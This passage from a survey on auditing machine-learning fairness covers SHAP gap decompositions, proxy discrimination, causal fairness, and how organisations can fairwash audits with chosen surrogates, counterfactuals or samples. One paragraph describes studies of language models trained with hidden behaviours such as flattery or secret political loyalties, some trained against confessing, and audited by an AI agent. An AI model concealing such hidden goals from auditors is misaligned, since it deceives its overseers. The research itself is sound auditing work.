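where $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average score of the identity words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment with BERT and integrated gradients, the gap between the races in the share of toxic comments that the model missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap in accuracy, however, rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points. Across methods, the gap in missed toxic comments shrank most consistently, and other measures improved in some settings and not in others.

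In their last test, Wang and colleagues used explanations to choose the fairest of several versions of a model, with seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each larger one. They ranked the versions by the average score the explanations gave to identity words on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with one based on actual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring unfairness on the validation set by swapping groups. For the larger models, this simpler method ranked the versions perfectly.

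A method can detect biased predictions and still choose the wrong model because a correlation ignores scale. Take two invented models and three comments:

| | Model A: score | Model A: unfairness | Model B: score | Model B: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Comment 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Comment 3 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Within each model, the score ranks the comments perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But model A has the lower average score and twice the unfairness, so an auditor who chose by score would pick the worse model. Wang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their experiment, because methods for reducing bias change both a model's decisions and how its attributions behave. A lender makes the same mistake if it presents lower SHAP values for race as proof that its new model is fairer.

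The study showed that explanations can confirm a bias, but not that they can discover one, because the researchers chose race, gender and religion in advance. Detection still worked when they searched for only a few pronouns instead of 222 words per gender, so the word list can be incomplete. But someone still has to know which attribute to look for, and that person could measure the bias directly by swapping the group mentioned in the input.

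### What a planted-bias test can certify

Failure on a planted bias is strong evidence against a method. The artefacts that Adebayo and colleagues planted changed at least 85% of the predictions they could have changed, and few real biases are that strong. If a method misses the blur, an auditor has no reason to expect it to find a faint bias of a similar kind. Unlike a real audit, the test can also measure false alarms, because the researchers know which models are sound.

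Success is harder to interpret, since it may depend on how the researchers planted the bias. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in over 80% of attempts when the models had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped only modestly when the models had learned from example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the most effective training against confessing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can read a planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for making planted behaviours more realistic, and reports that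 models' scores on these criteria correlate with how easy the models are to audit.

A tool that finds planted behaviours may also be no help with natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours by language models in response to mostly real user prompts. An AI agent then predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in tests with planted behaviours. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a bias, and these tools are not feature attributions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a success rate on planted biases will hold for real ones.

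An auditor can partly test whether explanations would reveal an unsuspected bias by planting one in a copy of the audited model, or in a similar model trained on the same kind of data. The planted bias should resemble the ones that matter in that setting, such as a slight penalty for applicants from certain postcodes. The auditor can then weaken it step by step to find the smallest effect that the explanations reveal to someone who doesn't know what was planted. The audit report can state that figure, but the test cannot rule out kinds of bias that nobody thought to plant.

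## What can an explanation show when the model never sees race or sex?

If race is not among a model's inputs, feature attributions cannot score it and counterfactual explanations cannot mention it. We can learn little from its absence about how the model affects different races. The lender who approves everyone with postcode 1 does not use race, yet approves 90% of race 1 and 10% of race 0.

Audits often confuse three questions:

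| Question | How to test it | Approve when postcode = 1 | Approve when race = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use race? | Change race in the input and query again | no | yes |
| Does it use a proxy for race? | Measure how well an input predicts race, and how much it affects the output | yes | no |
| Do its decisions differ by race? | Count approvals | 80-point gap | 100-point gap |

Counterfactual explanations and marginal SHAP values can provide evidence of whether a model uses race, although a model can use race even when race has a SHAP value of zero. They can also show that postcode affects the model's predictions, but the auditor needs separate data to learn that postcode predicts race. An explanation of a single decision cannot show how outcomes differ between racial groups.

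*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) compares similar distinctions in European Union and United States law. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, which is almost always unlawful. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and an organisation can defend such a rule with a proportionate justification. The closest American concepts are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

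Using a proxy can be either direct or indirect discrimination. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. A postcode that matches race for 90% of applicants is much less closely tied to race, so the lender's rule looks more like indirect discrimination. American law defines disparate treatment more narrowly. Most American scholars have assumed that a developer avoids it by leaving out protected attributes, unless someone deliberately chose the other inputs to disadvantage a group. Evidence that a model ignores race could therefore help a lender defend against a claim of disparate treatment, but it would do little against one of disparate impact.

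### What makes an input a proxy?

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, how well an input predicts the protected attribute, from proxy use, how much that input drives the model's predictions. Discrimination by proxy requires both. For example, networks predicted patients' race from X-rays, which shows that the X-rays had proxy capacity but not that any diagnostic model used them as a proxy.

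Checking inputs one at a time can miss a strong proxy. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) examined a model with 90 inputs. The single input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. A feature attribution would spread this proxy over 58 scores, which might all look harmless. Another combination had an association of only 0.40 but about 40 times as much influence on the output as the 58-input combination.

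"Use" is also ambiguous. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found four ways to define it, each with its own notion of causation. Weerts and colleagues show why the choice matters with an example of a hiring model that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject in the input barely changes the score. But computer science students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied a different subject would also have different experience, and therefore a different score. An auditor can measure the effect of changing one input by querying the model, but needs a theory of how people gain experience to measure the effect of having studied a different subject.

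An auditor who looks for proxies will usually find many, because some learning algorithms use any input even slightly associated with the outcome. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* suggests examining the proxies with the largest effects first. Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether using it is wrong, which *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) calls a normative judgement.

### Explaining the gap itself

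Shapley values can divide a disparity among the features in the same way as they divide a single prediction. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, did this for demographic parity and other measures. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the SHAP value of feature $i$ for person $x$. The feature's contribution to the gap is the difference between its average SHAP values in the two groups:

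$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X) \mid A=0].$$

Each person's SHAP values sum to the output minus the overall average, which cancels between the groups, so the contributions sum to the gap:

$$\sum_i \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=0].$$

Begley and colleagues reach this result by a longer route, multiplying the output by a number that depends on the person's group before computing the Shapley values. The simpler form appears in the SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, which shares its title with a 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg. The auditor has to know each applicant's group, even if the model doesn't use it as an input.

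For the lender, postcode has a SHAP value of $+0.5$ for applicants with postcode 1 and $-0.5$ for the others. The group averages are

- race 1: $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.4$;
- race 0: $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.4$.

Postcode therefore contributes $0.4 - (-0.4) = 0.8$, the whole gap of 80 points, and race contributes nothing. Under the rule "approve when race = 1", race would contribute all 100 points. These are marginal values. Conditional values would split the 80 points equally between race and postcode.

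Begley and colleagues show why an auditor should look beyond the protected attribute. They retrained a model of census incomes until its output no longer depended on sex. More than 98% of its predictions stayed the same, and the gap between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The contribution of sex to the gap dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. A developer can shift contributions from one feature to another in this way, but their total falls only if the gap does.

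The SHAP tutorial tests the decomposition on simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. When the records understated women's incomes, the model rated women as riskier, and the decomposition correctly attributed the gap to reported income. In another simulation, the records missed some of the women's defaults and understated their job histories. These errors cancelled out, leaving an overall gap too small to detect, but the decomposition revealed both. The missing defaults showed up in the contribution of a shopping score that was correlated with sex. When the tutorial added sex to the inputs, that contribution moved entirely to sex, while the contribution of job history did not change. Adding sex to the inputs can therefore help distinguish errors in the recorded outcomes from errors in a feature, though this has been shown only in a simulation where the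 answer was known.

Whether a feature helps or harms each group affects which repair makes sense. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, imagine a model in which income raises acceptance for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the weight of income would narrow the gap but make both groups worse off. If marital status instead helps men and harms women, reducing its weight would narrow the gap and help women. They also provide a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently to the two groups. On census data, most of their calculations found that marital status penalised men, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it was a major source of the gap. The two studies remove features in different ways, which may explain the conflict, but an auditor should not base a repair on one decomposition alone.

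All these calculations require querying the model. For cases where the auditor has only records of past decisions, or where a person makes the final decision, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes estimating each feature's "potential" contribution from statistical associations. This is weaker evidence because, if race and postcode corresponded exactly across applicants, the auditor could not tell from the records which of them the lender used.

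### When the averages agree

A decomposition of average scores can miss a large gap in decisions. An example from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) can be adapted to lending. Scores in group A are $-2$ or $2$, and scores in group B are $-1$ or $1$, with the two values equally common in each group. The model outputs the score and ignores group membership, which gets a SHAP value of zero for everyone in both the marginal and the conditional version. The average score is also zero in both groups, so there is no gap to decompose. But a lender that approves scores above 1.5 will approve half of group A and nobody in group B. The auditor should therefore decompose the decisions, rather than the scores as the SHAP tutorial does.

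Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of explanations:

1. Compute SHAP values for a sample of people.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values, leaving out the value for the protected attribute itself.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on new people. If the explanations carry no information about the group, it will be 0.5.

For the lender, the inspector's only input is the postcode values. Given a random applicant of race 1 and one of race 0, it ranks them correctly 81% of the time and ties them 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.90. This gives the auditor no information beyond the approval rates.

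The method adds more when two groups receive equal decisions for different reasons. Mougan and colleagues construct data for a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature averages $-2$ and the second $+2$, and in the other the averages are reversed. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, but the SHAP values still show who belongs to which group.

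Mougan and colleagues call it unequal treatment when a model's explanations differ between groups. The name is misleading, because the model applies the same formula to everyone, and two people with the same features get the same score and the same explanation. If one group tends to have high incomes and the other high savings, a lender that counts both could fail the test without treating anyone differently because of their group. When the researchers tested for differences between racial groups in US census data, their inspector, a classifier that predicts a person's group from the explanations, relied most on education and less on working hours. An auditor can use that result to decide where to look, but not to determine whether using education is unfair.

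A low AUC does not prove equality either, because the inspector may be too simple. With the scores $\pm 2$ and $\pm 1$, a logistic regression inspector, the kind used in most of these experiments, would get an AUC of 0.5, even though the size of the score identifies the group.

### The same data, two histories

Suppose the auditor has established that postcode accounts for the whole gap of 80 points. Two different histories could explain the link between postcode and race:

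- Landlords in the postcode-1 area turn away people of race 0, so race affects where people live.
- Family origin accounts both for people's race and for where their families settled, and no landlord discriminated.

Both histories can produce the same table of applicants, in which case the model, approval rates, SHAP values and decomposition would also be identical. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) formally defines the effects that distinguish them. The direct effect of race is zero in both histories. If landlords discriminate, the 80 points are an indirect effect of race that passes through postcode. If family origin explains the pattern, the 80 points are a spurious effect, meaning that they come from a shared cause.

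Legal scholars also define proxies by their causal histories. As Weerts and colleagues report, Prince and Schwarcz ask whether an input predicts the outcome because of the protected attribute. On this view, an insurer that uses membership of a Huntington's disease support group discriminates by proxy, since membership predicts health costs only because of the gene. A hiring model that uses vocabulary might disadvantage religious applicants if education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. Prince and Schwarcz would not call that proxy discrimination, because vocabulary predicts performance through education, not religion. In both cases, the input correlates with a protected attribute and with the outcome.

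Causal assumptions can reverse a finding. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) divides an income gap of about 17 points between men and women into direct, indirect and spurious parts. It classes most of the gap as spurious, through a variable called "relationship" that it treats as a shared cause. Begley and colleagues treat the variable of the same name in their census data as a proxy for sex, reasonably, since its values include "husband" and "wife". An analyst who assumed that sex affects "relationship" would count that part of the gap as an effect of sex.

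People can agree on the causal history and still disagree about which effects are unfair. The strict standard of counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Path-specific fairness lets group membership affect the prediction through some causal routes but not others, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that it leaves institutions to decide which. A lender could accept the route through income and reject the one through postcode, or accept both. If the audited organisation makes this choice, the auditor should also report the result under other choices.

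### Unfairness outside the model

In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) argue that audits of a model's inputs and outputs can miss unfairness elsewhere in the pipeline. They simulated hiring among 2,000 job seekers. Age and gender affected who applied, and 23% of one gender applied compared with 63% of the other. Experience grew with age at a different rate for each gender. Past interview decisions favoured experienced applicants, but also older applicants of one gender and younger applicants of the other.

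Hansen and Loftus explained models of these decisions with partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies. If the model uses only experience, the plot can show the effect of experience but not why one gender has less of it. If the model also uses age and gender, a single plot for age averages a rise for one gender with a fall for the other, and can hide both. Separate plots for each gender avoid this problem, but the auditor has to think of drawing them.

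An auditor could find some of this unfairness by counting interviews, but not the effect of who applied. Suppose there are 1,000 job seekers of each gender, 230 of one and 630 of the other apply, and the model interviews half the applicants from each. Demographic parity holds among applicants, yet 115 people of one gender get interviews and 315 of the other. To find this difference, the auditor needs data on people who never applied, which the model can't provide. Hansen and Loftus tested only one kind of plot, on invented data, and left LIME and SHAP to later work, but this part of their argument applies to any method that examines only the model.

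### Dividing a real gap in mortgage refusals

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) tries to separate the direct and indirect effects of race in 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State. Lenders refused black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often. To estimate the direct effect, Rajamanickam compares refusal rates by race after giving both groups the same distribution of financial features, such as debt relative to income. The paper attributes about 23% of the gap to direct discrimination and the rest to differences in finances, which it traces to structural inequality.

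Rajamanickam argues that the 23% is a conservative lower bound, even if unmeasured factors such as inherited wealth affect both people's finances and lenders' decisions. The proof does not support this, because it assumes that the refusal rate among people who have certain finances equals the rate that would result if people were given those finances. The two are equal only if no such factor exists. For example, a black applicant who has reached the same debt ratio as a white applicant despite lower wages may have more inherited wealth, and the lender may take that into account. The true direct effect could then be larger or smaller than the estimate. The direct effect also includes the influence of anything the lenders knew that is missing from the data, so it does not by itself show that they considered race.

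### Can an auditor identify unfair explanations without causal assumptions?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that this is impossible. They call explanations fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations is the same in every group:

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b).$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation a person receives, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains every feature except the protected attribute and its proxies.

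One of their arguments is a proposition that, for any method that only queries the model, there are a fair and an unfair model that receive the same explanations. The proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. This assumes that the two kinds of input look different, so it fails if the auditor queries the model on real applicants. The argument also conflicts with the definition of fairness, which concerns only explanations, so two models that get the same explanation for every applicant are either both fair or both unfair. The argument, which uses no causal assumptions, does support the more familiar point that explanations can look fair when decisions are not.

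They also argue, correctly, that nobody can observe the same person as a member of two groups, but the formula doesn't require this. It compares different people who share the relevant features, and an auditor can estimate both sides of it from records if each group has enough such people. Deciding which features are relevant is the difficult part. The lender passes if postcode counts as relevant, because everyone with the same postcode gets the same explanation whatever their race. It fails if postcode counts as a proxy, because 90% of race 1 but only 10% of race 0 get a positive score for postcode.

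The claim is right about a more demanding question, which is whether the explanation for this applicant would have been different if they had been of another race, with all that this would have changed in their life. Answering that requires causal assumptions, as questions about what would have happened usually do.

The survey's accounts of other work also need checking against the originals. Popoola and Sheppard report that Begley and colleagues found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients in healthcare, but Begley and colleagues worked with census incomes and predictions of reoffending, and they decomposed gaps in the models' predictions. Popoola and Sheppard also describe a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues as an impossibility proof in one place and elsewhere as a set of specific constructions, not a general theorem.

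Without a causal history, an auditor can still calculate limits on the effect of race, which is called partial identification. Half the lender's applicants are of race 1, and those of race 1 who were approved make up 45% of all applicants. If everyone had been of race 1, these people would still have been approved, and the half who are of race 0 might or might not have been. The approval rate would therefore have been between 45% and 95%. Approved applicants of race 0 make up 5% of all applicants, so if everyone had been of race 0, the rate would have been between 5% and 55%. The effect of being race 1 instead of race 0 therefore lies between $45 - 55 = -10$ and $95 - 5 = 90$ points. This range includes both the 80-point effect in the history where landlords discriminate and the zero effect in the history where they don't. To narrow it, the auditor needs evidence about how people came to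 live where they do.

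## Can an auditor tell when an explanation or its data were chosen to flatter the model?

An organisation under audit often supplies the explanation, the data behind it, or both. Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can miss reliance on race in a model designed to conceal it, because they query the model on unrealistic inputs. But an organisation can also mislead an auditor with an ordinary model and a sound method, by choosing which of several results to hand over. Each result may be genuine, and the auditor may be unable to tell whether the organisation chose it to flatter the model or chose it arbitrarily.

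### Why there is room for choice

Many surrogate models imitate a complex model about equally well but can show different amounts of bias, because fidelity limits how many errors a surrogate makes, not which group they favour. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of 500 applicants in group A and 40% of 500 in group B. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the model about 50 of the 1,000 applicants. Each disagreement can change the gap in approval rates by 0.2 percentage points, so the surrogate can show a gap of anything from 10 to 30 points, depending on which applicants it gets wrong. The distortion can be larger when one group is small. If group B had only 100 members, 50 errors could raise its approval rate from 40% to 90%.

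Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in 2019 that choosing among such surrogates can make an unfair model look considerably fairer. Their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), examined whether an auditor could detect this from the surrogate's fidelity. On four standard datasets, surrogates chosen to flatter the model on one sample of people usually had similar fidelity and apparent fairness on people outside that sample. A flattering surrogate can also still fit after the organisation changes its model. On census data, one matched a neural network on 95% of people and three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Watching for a drop in fidelity would therefore miss most cases.

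They propose measuring the room for choice directly. The auditor fixes a type of surrogate, such as logistic regression, and searches for the one that shows the smallest disparity while still imitating the model well enough:

$$\min_{e}\ \text{unf}(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(e) \le v.$$

Here $\text{unf}(e)$ is the disparity that surrogate $e$ shows, $L(e)$ is its error in imitating the model, and $v$ is the largest error the auditor will accept. A matching search for the largest disparity gives the other end of the range. The search needs only a sample of people and the model's decisions about them.

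Suppose the model has a gap of 20 points. If acceptable surrogates show gaps of 17 to 22 points, it hardly matters which one the organisation hands over. But if the gaps range from 3 to 25 points, an auditor can learn very little about the model's fairness from a single surrogate. In the experiments, the range was wider for a neural network trained on census incomes than for one trained on COMPAS, so it was easier to choose a flattering surrogate on the census data.

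A wide range shows that someone could have chosen a flattering surrogate, but not that they did, since a surrogate may fall at the bottom of the range by accident. An auditor can still ask for the range along with the surrogate, or compute it, and should give little weight to a reassuring surrogate when the range is wide.

### An honest surrogate can understate the gap

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), prove that a surrogate can make a model look fairer even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Let $p_a$ be the share of group $a$ that the model approves. Let $T_a$ be the surrogate's true-positive rate, the share of those people whom it also approves, and $F_a$ its false-positive rate, the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. "True" here means in agreement with the model, whatever the person later did. The surrogate's approval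 rate for the group is then

$$p_a T_a + (1-p_a)F_a.$$

If the two rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

$$\text{surrogate's gap} = (T - F) \times \text{model's gap}.$$

Take the lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a surrogate with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$. The surrogate approves

- $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of group A;
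- $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 42\%$ of group B.

The surrogate shows a gap of 16 points when the true gap is 20. Group A has more approvals that errors can turn into refusals, and group B has more refusals that errors can turn into approvals, so errors made at the same rates in both groups bring their approval rates closer together. The gap shrinks unless the surrogate is perfect, with $T = 1$ and $F = 0$.

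Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate when the model itself is unfair. The calculation doesn't fully support this, because it assumes equal error rates in both groups. A surrogate with unequal error rates can show the gap correctly or exaggerate it. For example, the surrogate "approve when race = 1" showed a gap of 100 points for a lender whose real gap was 80. They set such cases aside, arguing that no organisation would want to hand over a surrogate that makes it look worse. An auditor can still learn from the theorem that a somewhat smaller gap in the surrogate is not evidence of dishonesty.

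### Comparing the surrogate's errors across groups

When the error rates differ, the surrogate's gap has two more terms:

$$(T_B - F_B)\times\text{model's gap} \;+\; (T_A - T_B)\,p_A \;+\; (F_A - F_B)(1-p_A).$$

To flatter the model, a surrogate has to make these extra terms negative, by refusing more of group A or approving more of group B than the model does. The invented example below compares two surrogates of the same lending model, each with 90% fidelity in both groups.

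| Surrogate | Group | Approves, of those the model approves | Approves, of those the model refuses | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | A | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Even-handed | B | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Flattering | A | 85% | 2.5% | 52% |
| Flattering | B | 97.5% | 15% | 48% |

The flattering surrogate shows a gap of only 4 points. The error rates distinguish the two, but fidelity would not, even if the auditor measured it separately for each group.

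FRAUD-Detect, the detector that Shamsabadi and colleagues built on this idea, lists four rates for each group: $C_a = [T_a,\; F_a,\; 1-F_a,\; 1-T_a]$. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D = \sum_i C_{A,i}\,\log\frac{C_{A,i}}{C_{B,i}}.$$

The even-handed surrogate scores 0 and the flattering one 0.24. The auditor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

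The detector suits cases where customers who suspect bias pool their data and the decisions they received, and the company responds with a surrogate. The auditor needs these records and the ability to query the surrogate, but not access to the company's model. The experiments used COMPAS (with defendants compared by race), census incomes (about 48,800 people, by sex) and a Portuguese bank's marketing records (about 41,200 customers, by age). The researchers trained four types of model on each dataset, explained them with decision trees and logistic regression, and repeated the experiments ten times.

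The divergence generally rose as the surrogates became more flattering, but the size of the rise varied a great deal. For one type of model on COMPAS, halving the gap shown by the decision-tree surrogates quadrupled the divergence. Between what the researchers label 5% and 50% fairwashing, the average divergence rose from 0.10–0.17 to 0.16–0.26 on COMPAS, depending on the model and surrogate, but only from 0.03–0.05 to 0.03–0.06 on the bank's records. A threshold of 0.10 would therefore flag many barely altered surrogates on COMPAS and miss heavily altered ones on the bank's records. An auditor has to set the threshold separately for each case, without knowing what an honest surrogate would have scored.

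Surrogates built in good faith also vary in fidelity between groups, sometimes a lot, as LIME's explanations for law students did. A high divergence may mean only that the surrogate was too simple for one group, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask how the organisation trained the surrogate and which others it tried.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. They report that the company's surrogates still showed gaps above 10 points, too large to pass as fair, but this result depends on the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, the fairest surrogate that stayed under a threshold of 0.1 still showed a gap of 10.7 points. Under a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate could show no gap at all. Of the two, only the 0.1 threshold works, but it would probably raise frequent false alarms because surrogates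 of that model already averaged about 0.10 at the mildest level of fairwashing.

An auditor who has the pooled records and knows each person's group can also count the model's approvals directly, without a surrogate. This gives the gap in approval rates between the groups in these records, without any dilution or selection by the company. The detector is still useful for judging whether the company's explanation should be believed on other matters, such as why applicants were refused.

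### Cherry-picked counterfactual explanations

A refusal usually has many counterfactual explanations, and the organisation needs to show only one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a woman whose lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender does not mention this explanation, although it changes one feature instead of two and the lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible.

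Their definition has three ingredients: the models the organisation considered, the methods it used to generate explanations, and a rule for ranking the results. Together these determine a ranked list of explanations for each person. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of that list. The definition therefore depends on the ranking rule, and reasonable rules disagree. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Two of the changes that would get her the loan are these:

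| What would have to differ | Features changed | Distance, after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000; male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000; permanent job; age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Counting changed features favours the explanation that reveals the role of sex, while measuring distance favours, by a small margin, the one that conceals it. Both rules are standard, so an organisation that chooses its rule after seeing the candidates can defend either answer. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when an organisation leaves out part of what it did in this way.

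How much an auditor can detect depends on access. With full access, the auditor has the organisation's code, model, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and ranking rule, and can rerun everything to check whether each explanation ranks first. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census data with an organisation that avoided any explanation mentioning sex, marital status or relationship. When the stated rule was distance, ten cases were enough to detect the avoidance. When the rule was the number of changed features, the same ten cases did not reveal it because many explanations tied, but eight of the first 100 cases did.

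The auditor should therefore check many cases. If 8% of explanations conflict with the stated rule, a random sample of ten cases has a 43% chance of missing all of them, while a sample of 50 has a chance of less than 2%. Even if every explanation matches, the auditor learns only that the stated procedure could have produced them. The organisation may still have run another procedure first and discarded the results.

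An auditor with only partial access can detect much less. If the organisation names its method but not the random seeds, the auditor can't reproduce individual explanations. The auditor might instead check whether the explanations are worse than expected, since avoiding sensitive features should force larger or less natural changes. Hinns and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of runs of DiCE, a widely used generator of counterfactual explanations. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so chance often affects the number of changes more than the restriction does. Random variation was also often larger than the effect of cherry-picking on the explanations' distance from the original input and on how realistic they looked.

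An auditor who has only the explanations can almost never tell whether they were chosen to flatter the model. Without limits on the model, method or ranking rule, any explanation could be the best one under some combination of them. Detection becomes possible when an organisation commits to a simple kind of model. Suppose a lender says that it uses a linear scorecard, and rejected customers compare their letters. A woman was told she would have been approved if she had earned more, and a man was told he would have been approved if he had earned less. Extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction in a linear scorecard, so the same scorecard can't have produced both explanations.

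Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the organisation's choice of explanation in advance. A regulator could prescribe the ranking rule, the seeds and the amount of computation for a whole sector, such as banking. An auditor who can query the model can also change the applicant's sex and run it again, rather than rely on the explanation the organisation chose.

### Testing a submitted sample

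Data can also be chosen to flatter the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues found in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that the choice of background data can change a SHAP explanation of the same model. A sample of past decisions can likewise misrepresent the full records. The obvious defence is to test whether the sample looks like a random draw from those records.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies audits with three parties. The organisation submits a sample, an auditor computes a fairness measure on it, and a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset checks that the sample is representative. The measure is the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. Regulators often want a ratio of at least 0.8.

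Most of the authority's tests work as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the submitted sample and the full dataset.
2. Draw many random samples of the same size from the full dataset and measure their distances too.
3. Reject the submitted sample if it lies further away than 95% of the random ones.

There are seven tests because different distances measure different things. Some compare only group membership and decisions, while others compare whole records. A sample counts as manipulated if it fails any test. Altered records were easy to catch because the full dataset often contains no identical records, which makes one of the distances infinite. Samples that contained only real records, but in skewed proportions, were harder to catch.

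The researchers then looked for the highest ratio that a manipulated sample could show while passing all seven tests:

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
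| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Some undetected samples came near 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, even when the organisation had to submit a fifth of its records, but none did on the other four. The income and travel data started close to the legal threshold, so a small distortion was enough. In the bank data, only about 1% of the records are positive, so a sample of 2,000 has roughly 20 positive cases. Swapping a few of them changes the ratio a great deal but barely changes the sample as a whole. Larger samples helped on every dataset.

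Combining tests also increases false alarms. An honest sample has a 5% chance of failing any one test. If the seven tests were independent, 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can't be below 5%. To wrongly accuse no more than 5% of honest organisations, an authority would have to make each test more lenient, which would let more manipulated samples pass.

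The tests' biggest assumption is that the authority has the full, genuine dataset. If it does, it can compute the ratio on all the records and ignore the sample. The tests then mainly serve to show that the organisation misled the auditor, which may carry its own penalty. If the organisation has doctored the full dataset as well, the tests compare one distorted dataset with another. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the organisation pick the sample, and to demand a large one when they can't avoid it.

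### Checking against a second source

An auditor can also look for records that the organisation doesn't control, such as the customers' pooled decisions in the FRAUD-Detect scenario. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) develops this idea for online platforms that give auditors a special query interface. A platform could run one model behind this interface and another for its users. If the interface's answers are fair and consistent with each other, an auditor who sees only those answers can't detect the substitution, however many queries they make.

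To check for manipulated data, an auditor can compare the audit interface with what ordinary users see. If the two sources should match exactly, a single discrepancy shows that something is wrong. Usually they match only roughly. For example, a recruitment platform's audit interface may record each applicant's gender, while the public site shows only names and CVs. The auditor has to guess gender from first names, so some discrepancies will come from wrong guesses.

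The test allows for wrong guesses. Suppose the guesses are right 94.2% of the time, as a simple rule based on name endings was for French names. An honest platform would then produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor sets a threshold that an honest platform would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and treats a mismatch count above that threshold as evidence of manipulation.

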